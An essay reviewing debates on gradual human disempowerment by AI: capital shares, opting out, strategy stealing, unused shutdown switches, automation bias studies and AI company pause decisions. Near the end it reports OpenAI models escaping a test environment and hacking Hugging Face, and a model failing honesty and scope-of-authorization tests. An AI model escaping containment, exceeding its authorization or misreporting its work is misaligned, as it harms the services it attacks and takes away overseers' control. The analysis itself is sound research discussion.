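The usual answer is to buy a little of everything through an index fund. Beren replies that most of the growth in such periods comes from new firms, while an index fund mainly holds established ones. Many industrialists started with a small loan, bought one factory or mine, and paid for the next out of profits. Outsiders had little chance to buy a share of these businesses while they were growing fastest.

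Owners also fail to capture everything others earn with their capital. A landlord knew roughly what a field would yield, so he could set a rent that took nearly all the tenant's surplus. He had much less idea what a cotton mill on the same field would earn, and the mill owner kept whatever it earned above the rent. Beren expects independent AI systems to keep and reinvest such surpluses too.

Small losses of this kind add up. The following figures are invented and assume that the economy doubles ten times and that people own all of it at the start. People keep a fixed part of the growth on their own capital, and the rest goes to AI systems, which keep all the growth on theirs.

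| Part of the growth that people keep | People's share after ten doublings | Growth in people's own wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 974 times |
| 90% | 60% | 613 times |
| 50% | 6% | 58 times |

Beren thinks that established owners today probably capture less than half of new value. In the scenario that matches this estimate, people would be 58 times richer and own about a sixteenth of the economy. They would lose relative power while living very comfortably, and Beren expects this to take decades or even centuries. Human political power might last longer than economic power.

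The figures hold only if humans never regain what they lose. During the Industrial Revolution, much of the new wealth went to people outside the aristocracy, some of whom then bought estates and married into titled families. Humans would also found new companies in an AI economy and regain some of what they had lost.

Owners may also lose control well before they lose their shares. Managers already know more about their companies than investors do, and Beren expects AI managers to widen that gap. People might still have "nominal ownership and oversight" of the economy after the practical point of no return. A critic of the disempowerment argument replied that most shareholders already have no idea what their companies are doing and still do well. Shareholders who want only the dividend can remain ignorant as long as somebody makes sure that the company pays it.

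### How well the comparison holds

Commenters on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* disputed its historical example. One argued that the heirs of European nobility are still very rich on average, so the example counts against the argument. Others replied that this leaves out the families that lost everything to conquest, revolution or land reform. Eighteenth-century Europe had perhaps 3 or 4 million nobles, about 2 per cent of the population, and a far smaller proportion lives on inherited land today. Another reader asked for statistics on what happened to the typical aristocrat, but nobody provided any.

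British landowners did take part in industry. The Duke of Bridgewater built one of the first industrial canals in the 1760s to carry coal from his own mines. Many estates got into trouble only in the 1870s, when cheap American grain lowered farm incomes, and heavy taxes on inheritance followed. The House of Lords lost its veto in 1911 because an elected government insisted on removing it. Politics and foreign competition therefore caused some of the decline that Beren attributes to rapid growth.

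More recent evidence suggests that large fortunes can keep pace quite well. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* draws on the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the capital of the rich tends to grow faster than that of the poor, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Between 1980 and 2010, the largest American university endowments earned outsized returns, and those that started bigger did better. Piketty attributes this to large funds being able to hire better managers and choose from a wider range of investments. As long as this continues, the share of capital held by heirs rather than entrepreneurs will grow.

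This does not directly contradict Beren, who expects new owners to replace old ones slowly when growth is slow, and growth in those years was slow compared with what he has in mind. But it does suggest that the rich would fare better than ordinary savers, which again points towards power concentration.

The most serious objection came from a commenter, who argued that if aligned AI could compete with unaligned AI, and nobody used violence, people would probably keep most of the capital. It would be as if aristocrats who held a given percentage of the capital had also had the complete devotion of the same percentage of industrialists and workers. A mill owner who knew what the mill would earn would have told the landlord, so nobody could have exploited the landlord's ignorance.

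Beren largely accepts the premise. The argument concerns independent AI systems that can own, trade and reproduce, and Beren sees little direct economic reason to build those instead of systems that strictly follow instructions. Independent systems might still appear through mistakes, hostile people, or companies gradually giving their systems more autonomy. Beren recommends preventing this, partly by requiring human oversight. The comparison with the aristocracy is therefore a good warning about a world with many independent AI systems, but it does not show that people who owned obedient ones would lose their share.

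Duvenaud argues that loyal representatives might not be enough. He imagines monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a city where humans do all the important business. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who sincerely argue for their interests, while other humans care only about their own growth and security. The representatives can see what is happening, but they cannot always make money as freely as humans with no monkeys to look after, and they become a small and fairly powerless group. Governments and companies keep bidding for the forest or taxing it. Even monkeys with index funds eventually have to sell, and they then go broke paying rent.

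He admits that the analogy is complicated. Its most useful part is the rent. A family may own a fund that grows every year and still be unable to afford the land it lives on, if the price of land grows faster. But the representatives fall behind because serving monkeys permanently handicaps them, and Greenblatt disputes that serving humans would handicap an AI system in the same way.

### Whether a smaller share would be a loss

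One reader of Beren's essay agreed that humanity would probably lose its share but did not think this was necessarily bad. The reader argued that many individual aristocrats gained from industry. Some became industrialists, and over time they came to care more about other people's well-being than about the dominance of their class. Humans could likewise come to see sophisticated AI systems as people who, like children, deserve a part in the future. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* uses the same comparison to describe a peaceful transition in which humans and AI systems share power and both benefit.

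Duvenaud asked whether this meant surrendering in advance to whoever takes over and, if so, whether he could have all the reader's possessions. Anyone can approve of a conquest by first deciding to value the conqueror's welfare. He wanted to know whether the AI systems would include humans in their moral concern, which he did not think was obvious.

A falling share can go with a better life, as the table shows. But the aristocrats who lost their estates could still become bankers, officials or voters in a new society that needed their work as much as anyone's. People in a fully automated economy would have no comparable work to move into. Thezvi is much more pessimistic, and thinks humans would probably not survive long once AI systems controlled a growing share of real resources.

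### Property and the state

Owners keep their wealth only while a state enforces their claims. In his reply to Davidson, Kulveit wrote that people in Britain and America tend to think of property rights as very stable and forget how much those rights depend on the state. If people came to live on dividends or on taxes paid by AI companies, they would depend on the state even more. Davidson asked why, since all property already depends on enforcement. Another participant answered that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. A failure of enforcement would therefore do more harm than before, though it may be no more likely.

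An owner can also lose property without anyone breaking the law. A commenter listed manipulative advertising, small print and lobbying for new legislation as methods that companies already use and that far more intelligent systems could use much better. An honest AI representative would protect an owner fairly well against small print, but less well against a change in the law that the owner lacked the votes to stop.

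*Let them eat Nvidia chips* (2026) quotes the technology writer Ben Thompson, who finds it odd to suppose that AI could acquire fantastic abilities and still be subject to human control and to property law as people understood it in 2025. The essay itself is hopeful, concluding that there will be redistribution along the way unless an army of robots appears overnight. That is plausible while voters still have power. Shareholders therefore cannot count on the present rules, since the same voters could tax or take what they own.

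Existing law already keeps most people out of some of the best investments. The participant who answered on Kulveit's behalf pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, even with an AI adviser. This was an unintended effect of consumer protection rules and of regulation that discourages companies from listing on a stock exchange. The public can invest once a company lists its shares, but by then its fastest growth may be over.

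A critic asked how this could help AI systems overtake people, since the law would bar most AI systems too. The participant suggested that a few systems inside the most successful companies could multiply quickly and build on their advantage. The critic did not see why people with the same access and equally good AI advice would fall behind. Davidson concluded that the barriers would favour the humans whom the law allows to invest, at the expense of other humans and AI systems. He seems to be right about this, and the example is better evidence for power concentration than for the loss of all human power.

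### Compulsory investment

Davidson offered a rough proposal for spreading ownership more widely. The state would tax AI and give everyone some of the money. By law, people would have to invest it and could spend only the interest each year, and a strong custom would reinforce the rule. Everyone would then have an income from property, and the state would not have to decide on new payments every year.

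The advantage over an annual benefit is that people would own something the government would have to take from them, whereas it could quietly reduce a payment. Alaska, for example, has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue, but the state owns the fund, and in 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half. He could not have done that so easily if each resident had owned a separate account, though a determined legislature could still tax or abolish the accounts.

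If people spent all their interest, their capital would stay the same size while the economy grew. After the economy had doubled three times, their share of it would be an eighth of what it was at the start. To keep their share, they would have to reinvest enough interest for their capital to grow as fast as the economy, and spend only the rest.

Even then, the scheme would give citizens an income more reliably than it would give them control. Each citizen would own a tiny share of thousands of companies and have almost no reason to study any of them. Personal AI representatives could pool citizens' votes and cast them, and a few hundred million small shareholders acting together could dismiss a board. But whether the company could follow their instructions and stay in business would still depend on its competitors.

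## Whether people could opt out

Opting out means declining to delegate to AI or withdrawing delegation already made. A company's board could ignore its competitors, keep people in its decisions and accept lower profits. A board that has already delegated can switch off the system that runs its company. A patient can insist on a human doctor, and a country can keep AI out of its ministries. Many companies or governments can also agree to stop together. According to the gradual disempowerment argument, these choices lose their value even if no one forbids them, because whoever makes them falls behind those who do not.

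### Avoiding AI in one's own life

A person can manage without a smartphone as long as her bank has a branch in town. If most customers switch to the app and the branch closes, she has to take a bus to another one. She still has the right to go without a smartphone, but other people's choices have made it harder.

Kulveit and colleagues expect a similar network effect in culture. As AI systems carry more of people's conversation, entertainment and public debate, anyone who avoids the systems will miss more of all three. Some parts of culture might eventually become practically inaccessible without an AI intermediary. They compare this to people's existing need for lawyers to deal with the legal system.

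The comparison with lawyers is less alarming than the prediction about AI mediation. Many courts let people argue their own cases, though those who do often fare badly. People who hire a lawyer can choose between several, dismiss one who does poor work and sue one who betrays them. A client who needs an intermediary loses little authority as long as she can replace him. AI mediation would be more dangerous if a handful of companies supplied every intermediary, or if users could not tell whether theirs served their interests.

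Avoiding AI also does little for a person's influence over institutions. Someone who never uses it still pays taxes to a ministry that does. But she can protect her own skills, friendships and habits of thought. If many people did the same, more people would at least be able to take work back from machines.

### Firms and countries that keep people in charge

Kulveit and colleagues expect states that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation to fall behind rivals that delegate these tasks to AI, just as companies would. If some countries gave up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the strongest economies might be those whose people had the least say.

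Speed is only one reason for this. A company that employs people has to pay minimum wages and social security contributions and follow safety rules, while few comparable rules apply to AI systems. Training a person takes years, but a company can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power. Firms and students also stop investing in a skill once they expect machines to take it over. In fifteen years, a hospital that wanted human radiologists might find that hardly anyone had trained in radiology, even if the hospital had never bought an AI system.

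Governments could remove part of the disadvantage by taxing labour less and AI more, and could require human oversight of critical decisions. The six authors include such rules among their proposals but expect them to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a rule sacrifices, the more a company gains by evading it. A national rule also does not bind competitors abroad. The authors still think stopgaps may be important steps towards something more robust.

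Kulveit and colleagues draw here on earlier work about competition between states. They summarise Dafoe's *On Technological Determinism* (2015) as arguing that economic and military competition constrain what happens on a large scale, even if everyone is free to make uncompetitive choices locally for a time. In *Anarchy as Architect*, MacInnes and colleagues (2024) argue that competitive pressure strongly influences how far states support human flourishing. Under competition, they write, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". They argue that an apparently beneficial invention can therefore make people worse off if it helps unequal societies to compete.

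Some countries can sustain uncompetitive choices for much longer than others. Starting in the 1630s, Japan's rulers banned most foreign trade and travel for more than two centuries. In 1853 an American squadron that included steam warships arrived to demand access. Japan signed a treaty the next year, and by the end of the century a new government had imported Western industry and rebuilt the army. But Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has never restored it, partly because other American states intervened when armed exiles invaded from Nicaragua.

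A country can evidently decline to compete for a long time if its rivals are far away or its allies are strong. A country that limited its use of AI might similarly rely on an ally that did not. Its citizens would then control their own government but depend on the ally for their safety.

### A contest with a deadline

The contest between Team A and Team B, in which only the more powerful team survives, comes from an exchange between Greenblatt and Krueger, one of the paper's six authors. Greenblatt preferred to imagine two AI companies at the start of a period of very rapid progress, with governments doing nothing. Company A cares only that AI systems descended from its own have power, while Company B wants its humans to control as much as possible. B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead.

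If B can already align its AI reliably, Greenblatt sees almost no disadvantage, and B wins nearly half the time.

If B does not yet know how to align its AI, it has to stop and work on the problem. Suppose it stops for one month. It then finishes first only if it began more than a month ahead, which is true over two of the six months in the range. Greenblatt guesses that a month's work might give B a 50 per cent chance of success, partly by relying on AI systems of doubtful trustworthiness because of the rush. The chance that B wins and its humans stay in charge is therefore:

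2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6

That is a third of the original chance. Waiting longer might not help. If a second month raised the chance of alignment to 75 per cent, B would finish first only one time in six, and its humans would stay in charge one time in eight.

Greenblatt pointed out that this loss depends on the winner taking everything. The table below compares his figures with a version in which both companies survive. It assumes, for illustration, that the companies start with equal resources, which double every year, so a month's delay leaves B with about 6 per cent less than A.

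| | Chance that B's humans control everything, if only one company survives | Average share that B's humans control, if both survive |
|---|---|---|
| No delay, alignment already solved | 50% | 50% |
| One month's delay, alignment certain to work | 33% | 49% |
| One month's delay, 50% chance that alignment works | 17% | 24% |

When both companies survive, nearly all of the loss comes from the risk that alignment fails, and almost none from the delay. This depends on how fast resources grow. If they doubled every month instead of every year, the figures in the right-hand column would fall to 33 and 17 per cent, the same as in a contest with only one survivor.

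Greenblatt would not call B's loss gradual disempowerment. In his view, B's humans lose because they failed to align their AI, and A's humans lose because they never cared about staying in control. If A's humans did care, the two companies could in principle agree to slow down together. But the race still affects how well B can align its AI. B had full authority over its own company throughout, yet it may have failed because it had only a month to spare instead of a year.

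### Paying once or every year

Greenblatt and Krueger also disagreed about whether keeping humans in control would set B back once or continually. In the following illustration, two groups start with equal resources and both survive. The group that keeps people in charge either loses a tenth of its resources at the start or falls 2 per cent further behind its rival every year.

| Years since the start | Share after a single loss of 10% | Share with a yearly loss of 2% |
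|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47% | 45% |
| 20 | 47% | 40% |
| 50 | 47% | 27% |
| 100 | 47% | 12% |

By the sixth year, the smaller yearly loss adds up to more than the other loss. The group can still grow much richer while its share falls. If its rival grew by 10 per cent a year, the group would grow by nearly 8 per cent and be about 43 times richer after fifty years. People might willingly accept that, unless their rival used its larger share to attack them or buy the land they lived on.

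Krueger expects checking AI systems to put people at a competitive disadvantage repeatedly. He imagines an honest AI system offering to build a successor that has only a 90 per cent chance of being aligned but will make its owners win if it is. He expects people to accept. If they accepted ten such offers in a row, the chance that every successor was aligned would be about 35 per cent. A group that refused would keep its trustworthy system but fall behind a luckier or more reckless rival.

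Greenblatt accepts that a system might fail to align its successors, but still regards this as a single loss. If B began with AI systems that were actively trying to keep humans in power, those systems would work on aligning the next generation. Researchers also need to discover a method only once, because everyone can then copy it.

Both could be right about different burdens. Discovering how to align an AI system looks like work that has to be done only once, while waiting for people to decide delays an institution for as long as they take part. So the more of an institution's conduct people want to decide for themselves, the closer their position comes to the right-hand column of the table.

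### Copying a rival's strategy

Greenblatt's idea that B could gather power just as A does is called strategy stealing, a term from game theory. Suppose the second player in noughts and crosses had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move, then follow that strategy as if playing second. Both players would be certain to win, which is impossible, so no such strategy exists. The proof works because both players have the same moves available and an extra move is never a disadvantage.

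Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) applied the idea to AI. The assumption is that whatever an unaligned AI could do to influence the distant future, a group of people with similar resources could do something comparable and gain about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if people can use it later for whatever they decide they want. If the assumption holds, people who start with half the world's resources and have aligned AI should end up with about half the influence over the future, however fiercely the other side competes.

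Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, thought the name misleading because the real task was to make the assumption true. Christiano replied that he had meant it as something to assume for the sake of an argument, and agreed that the research goal could use a better name. He listed ten ways the assumption could fail even if alignment succeeded. For example, an unaligned system could threaten to kill people, and they might have no equivalent threat because the system would be less fragile than they are.

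Another weakness is that an AI system that defers to its user will also defer to her mistakes, which Wei Dai argued an unaligned system could exploit. Christiano answered that a user who had heard car companies were profitable would not need to tell the system to start one. She could tell it to make money and to keep her in control of the company and its profits. Wei Dai objected that Christiano's earlier proposals described much narrower instructions, such as arranging a meeting for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. A system limited to such instructions would be easier to supervise but much less able to compete.

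People may also care about things other than future influence. In Christiano's example, humans hold 99 per cent of resources but spend only a tenth of them on the long term, while an unaligned AI spends all of its 1 per cent that way. The AI could end up with about 10 per cent of the influence instead of 1 per cent. He considers this a one-time loss that leaves most influence with people. Wei Dai replied that even a single loss could forfeit much of the future's potential value.

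Christiano was particularly worried about people handing resources to unaligned systems that seem like a good idea at the time. This does more damage than simply opting out. Suppose people with aligned AI hold 80 per cent of resources and unaligned systems hold the other 20. If people with 30 of those 80 points stop competing, the remaining human competitors have 50 points against 20, or about 71 per cent of the resources still in the contest. If the same people instead give their 30 points to an unaligned system, human competitors have only 50 per cent.

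Keeping a share of the world's wealth is also not enough to reach some goals. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* gives the example of people who want humanity to work out together what a good future would be. Their AI successors could simulate such a discussion and act on the result. But if it matters that real people take part, a minority cannot hold the discussion while everyone else is busy competing.

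### Switches that nobody uses

A principal who has already delegated to an AI system can still opt out by shutting it down, if the system allows it. Much technical research on AI safety aims to guarantee that systems will. In a post, GideonF asks what would follow if that research succeeded. The post assumes that developers can build powerful AI systems that shut down when asked, do not try to prevent shutdown, and do roughly what their principals intend. It then describes eight ways people could still lose power permanently. The post is a draft summary of a research project, and four of the six people who wrote "Gradual Disempowerment" advised on it, so it extends their argument more than it independently confirms it.

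In several of the eight paths, people end up with systems they can no longer shut down. Some principals might remove the off switch because they thought the system had moral rights, loved it, or believed it would govern better than any human. A dictator might want a trusted AI to succeed him. Board members might fear that a hacker or a colleague would use the switch against them. Legislators could give AI systems a legal right not to be shut down arbitrarily, or an AI-dominated culture could persuade people that shutting them down was wrong. Unaligned systems might also appear by accident, since systems whose goals happened to interfere with shutdown would survive more often. In another path, the switches still work but only a few people control them, which is power concentration.

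In the other three paths, the switch still works but people in general do not use it, so these paths test its value more directly. In the first, civilisation depends so heavily on AI that turning it off would be catastrophic. A country's AI systems might, for example, balance the power grid, schedule hospital operations and route food deliveries. Its government could turn them all off, but people would start dying within hours. GideonF adds that those who profit from the systems would lobby to deepen the dependence. They might even come to value the arrangement for its own sake and defend it after its drawbacks had grown sharply.

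Competition is another path, because an organisation that shuts down its AI must put people back in control or accept a less competitive system, and it then loses ground to organisations that do neither. Principals therefore stop using their veto, or those who use it disappear. One commenter thought this path looked "a bit too probable".

Both paths are less convincing if principals have something to switch to. A government that could replace one AI system with another overnight would not have to choose between its present system and paralysis. It could also take back delegated tasks in stages, starting with hospital schedules and leaving the grid until last. An organisation might also survive using its veto once. If a shutdown cost a company a tenth of its business and happened only in an emergency, the company would be in the same position as the group that paid once. A veto it had to use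 every month would be much harder to afford.

Davidmanheim, who had asked GideonF what control people would lose, also questioned whether the loss was new. If most citizens of a democracy wanted a company to turn off a particular data centre, they could not reliably make it do so today. Even a very large majority could not do it quickly, because the law protects the company. Companies already ignore some laws, and power is already concentrated, for reasons that have little to do with AI.

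Krueger disagreed with the last point, at least for recent years. He thought AI was already contributing to the trend, especially if one counts other technologies that process information, model people and help turn money into influence. He gave algorithmic trading and marketing as examples. He saw gradual disempowerment largely as a continuation of history, but expected Duvenaud to stress that things change once people become redundant. Davidmanheim thought the trend was at most a couple of decades old, and Krueger roughly agreed.

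Another participant defended the power of majorities. If most members of the US Congress wanted the data centre closed, and most voters cared enough to make them act, Congress could probably pass a law to close it, though this might take a year. The delay is meant to protect owners, and citizens could shorten it if they chose. It becomes dangerous when what they want to stop can change faster than they can legislate.

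### Living outside the competition

People who fell behind might still live well. Greenblatt expects feeding everyone to be cheap, and says machines could get energy more easily from sources other than food. Davidson thinks someone with decent savings could invest them, have no children and live for a very long time at little cost. He thinks it would be cheap even to keep everyone alive and let each person have up to eight children, although the limits would later have to be stricter.

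A commenter on *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* accepted that the rich could easily afford to keep humanity alive, but expected them to find something they would rather spend the money on. The commenter suggested that a government might make everyone upload their minds to computers to save money. It might instead support a new race of AI systems that imitated the best of humanity, or replay recordings of people's finest moments. Or it might allow unlimited reproduction, and someone would claim welfare payments for vast numbers of frozen embryos with AI brains legally attached.

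The objection does not depend on these fanciful examples. A low cost of living means that people outside the competition could be kept alive, but not that anyone would choose to do it. People with savings and secure property rights would not need anybody's generosity, but those without savings would need it every year.

Groups could also try to leave. A participant in the discussion of the paper said that for most of the last 10,000 years, people who disliked their society could move away and start another, and suggested that space colonies might restore this possibility. A colony of a few thousand people could more easily agree on rules and protect its culture. Another participant replied that colonies able to survive without Earth were decades away and would not be safe from hostile AI. The first answered that if disempowerment were gradual, AI could help build colonies while people still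 had enough resources to pay for them. But colonists who depended on AI for air and water would still face much of the same problem.

The Amish have opted out in a more modest way. Their communities in North America decide together which technologies to accept, and they have grown to several hundred thousand people while living beside a much richer economy. They still buy farmland at market prices and rely on courts and police they do not control. Kulveit and colleagues make a related comparison with Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists produce more elaborate traditional work and share it more widely, but their cultures remain marginal within the states around them.

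Whether such a life counts as disempowerment depends on what people are supposed to control. GideonF defines permanent disempowerment as humanity losing any meaningful influence over the state and direction of civilisation. Vladimir Nesov asked which civilisation this meant. Personal autonomy is control over one's own affairs rather than the whole world, and a human society might govern itself and have plenty of resources while a larger AI civilisation grew up around it. By that standard the Amish have opted out successfully, but they depend on their neighbours continuing to respect their boundaries. The human society Nesov describes would depend on AIs to do the same.

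### Stopping together

A common rule removes the disadvantage of acting alone. If both groups in the earlier example accepted the same 2 per cent yearly cost, each would keep half of their combined resources indefinitely. GideonF's last path assumes that people never agree on such a rule. According to the post, a world of automated organisations, each with a human veto, would not count as permanently disempowered as long as its principals might still coordinate.

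GideonF thinks each principal would like all the others to shut down their AI first, because the one who waited could then overtake them and shut down later from a position of strength. Since everybody can reason this way, nobody goes first. The post describes this as a prisoner's dilemma played only once, whereas Davidson expects people to play it repeatedly.

Who is right depends partly on how fast the economy moves. Rivals can discover cheating and respond before they have lost much if it gains a company 2 per cent in a year, but they may not get the chance if a month's head start doubles the company's resources. People might also leave the negotiation to AI systems whose attitudes to risk and bargaining were set when developers first aligned them. A system that had learned to hold out for a better offer could prevent an agreement that its owner would have accepted.

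The Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in 1987 to protect the ozone layer, shows what can make it easier for countries to stop something together. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Industry had affordable substitutes for most of the banned chemicals, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. When somebody broke the rules in the 2010s, scientists detected the extra emissions in the atmosphere and traced much of the increase to eastern China. An agreement to keep people in charge of ministries and companies would be harder to check, because a human signature on a decision does not show whether anyone thought about it.

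Davidson expects people to deal with a gradual problem as it develops, and adds that if everybody were about to lose everything, they would have an enormous incentive to stop it. Greenblatt similarly doubted that people would still be failing to coordinate by the time industry was literally boiling the oceans. One of the paper's authors was less hopeful and argued that the race to build AI was already damaging common interests every day and that nothing suggested it would stop.

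The group that gave up 2 per cent a year would still have 40 per cent of the combined resources after twenty years, which is enough to bargain with. But a slow loss makes it easy to postpone the bargaining. Waiting from the twentieth year to the twenty-first would reduce the group's share by less than half a percentage point, and so would waiting another year.

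## Whether people use the authority they retain

People who could still stop a gradual loss of power may keep putting off action. Kulveit and colleagues predict that people with formal authority will use it less as using it puts them at a greater disadvantage, because those who insist on using it will eventually lose their positions to others who do not. Greenblatt and Davidson predict that people will use their authority once they see what they stand to lose.

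Cases in which people had both the right and a reason to overrule an AI system are better evidence of whether people use their authority than a count of how rarely they overrule AI systems. The count cannot settle the question, because satisfied owners have no reason to intervene. In each case, the relevant facts are whether people intervened, what they lost by doing so and whether their decision lasted.

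### People who ask a chatbot what to do

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and the other two authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had co-written "Gradual Disempowerment".

They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not true to her own values, or her actions conflict with those values. In one example, a person who wants to protect a forest but is short of time asks an AI system to write her public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment she submits does not express her view, she has acted against her values, even though she was able to write her own. Deferring to an expert or losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars,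 does not by itself count as disempowerment.

Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for such harm, because a transcript rarely shows what someone values. One Claude model removed plainly irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest on a four-point scale from none to severe. More than 95 per cent of the ratings the researchers checked were within one point of a human's, which is a lenient standard on such a short scale.

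| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe reality distortion potential: the AI confirms delusions or supplies invented information | 0.076% |
| Severe value judgment distortion potential: the user systematically hands over moral judgments | Between 0.01% and 0.076% |
| Severe action distortion potential: the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% |
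| Signs that a user had adopted a false belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against her own values | 0.018% |

These rates are low, though a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 in the top row. The rates also varied widely by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use.

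In the worrying conversations, users typically asked for direction and followed it. Some asked for the exact words to send to a partner, sent them, and came back for the next message. They rarely objected to the advice. A few later regretted a message they had sent, saying "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to conversations in general. Approval was well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs, which suggests they had not noticed the beliefs were false. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year. The researchers could not say why, but the mix of users who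 chose to leave ratings may have changed.

Everyone in this sample could have ignored Claude and lost almost nothing, and writing their own messages would not have put them behind a rival. Their deference is therefore not an example of competition making authority useless. It bears more on Greenblatt's expectation that people with a capable adviser will ask it the right questions. A small number of users had such an adviser and mainly wanted it to agree with them or decide for them, much as Byrnes feared.

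Sharma and colleagues connect their study to the 2025 argument by predicting that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI systems. Suppose the staff of one campaign group send out whatever their AI assistant drafts, while the staff of another write every letter themselves. The first group produces ten times as many letters, even if they no longer express what its staff believe. If teams that rely on AI in this way win in many fields, more and more of the work that matters will diverge from human values. The study has no data on teams or competition between them. Sharma and colleagues also accept that gradual disempowerment could happen without situational disempowerment, since well-informed people acting on their own values could still lose their influence over institutions.

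### Reviewers who may say no

When an employer asks a person to approve an AI system's recommendations, that person has formal authority over each one. Experimenters can make some of the recommendations wrong to test whether she uses that authority.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested how errors in ChatGPT's recommendations affected diagnoses by 44 doctors in Pakistan. All of the doctors had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to judge AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for the others.

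If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the whole difference came from the other three, where the average score must have fallen by about 23 points, to roughly 62 per cent. The doctors evidently rejected or corrected much of the bad advice, but they still accepted a good deal of it, even though they were trained, had time to think and were free to disagree.

People without special training did worse in *No Thoughts Just AI*, a hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues (2025). The researchers asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 kinds of job, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI system. Without advice, or with unbiased advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the system strongly favoured one race, they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90 per cent of the time, although they could have overruled every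 recommendation.

Neither experiment penalised people for disagreeing. A claims reviewer with a daily quota would lose time whenever she investigated a recommendation, so she might overrule even fewer. But overruling a recommendation does not always improve the decision. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Where the AI was better, adding a person tended to reduce accuracy. An employer who kept reviewers in such a job to preserve human control would probably get less accurate decisions, even if the reviewers worked as fast as the machine.

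These results show that a right to overrule individual decisions protects people less than it appears to. They provide little evidence about boards and ministers, who make fewer decisions, have more at stake and can ask for a second opinion.

### A promise to stop

AI companies compete hard, and their leaders have repeatedly said that their products could be dangerous. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy promising to pause the training or release of more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. The company already had the right to pause, and the policy committed its leaders in advance to using it.

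The same leadership could also rewrite the policy, and in February 2026 it dropped the promise, which had lasted about two years and five months. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Of the recent corporate decisions, Anthropic's comes closest to what Kulveit and colleagues predict. The company kept its full authority to stop but announced that it would not do so in the circumstances where stopping would hurt it most, and no rival had to displace its leaders for this to happen.

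A critic could describe the same decision as a sensible use of authority. If one careful company stops while the others continue, it may lose its influence over the technology without making anyone safer. On this view, leaders who continue for that reason are in control and have judged that stopping would do too little good to justify the lost influence. But in a close race no company has a significant lead, so if every company made such a lead its condition for pausing, none would ever pause.

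### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

A company can also pause without having promised to. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI then stopped or delayed several projects, most of them involving reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does.

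| What OpenAI stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Resumed after two weeks, in August |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Began on 28 August |
| Training of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access in September | Resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began |
| The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI scrapped it and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

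The August decisions covered only part of OpenAI's work. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" and that smaller training runs and evaluations were continuing. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, described to reporters at the time an incredible feeling of urgency, partly to prepare for the same kind of development outside OpenAI.

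Giving up a finished product is a harder test of whether people will use their authority than delaying a training run. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the model had failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done.

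These decisions slowed OpenAI down. It wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", though it gave no figure. It didn't upgrade its main product for nearly two months, while Bloomberg described it as locked in a heated battle with Anthropic for business customers. But the company survived comfortably. When it released GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI claimed that the model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. The company was raising money at the time at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

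The critics can fairly count this in their favour. The leaders of a company under intense competition saw a danger and repeatedly used their authority, and no rival put them out of business for it. Some of the changes also lasted longer than the pauses. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after the new model's release, that it now considered it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access. It also required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and acknowledged that its requirements slowed releases, a delay that recurs with every model, unlike an 11-day stop.

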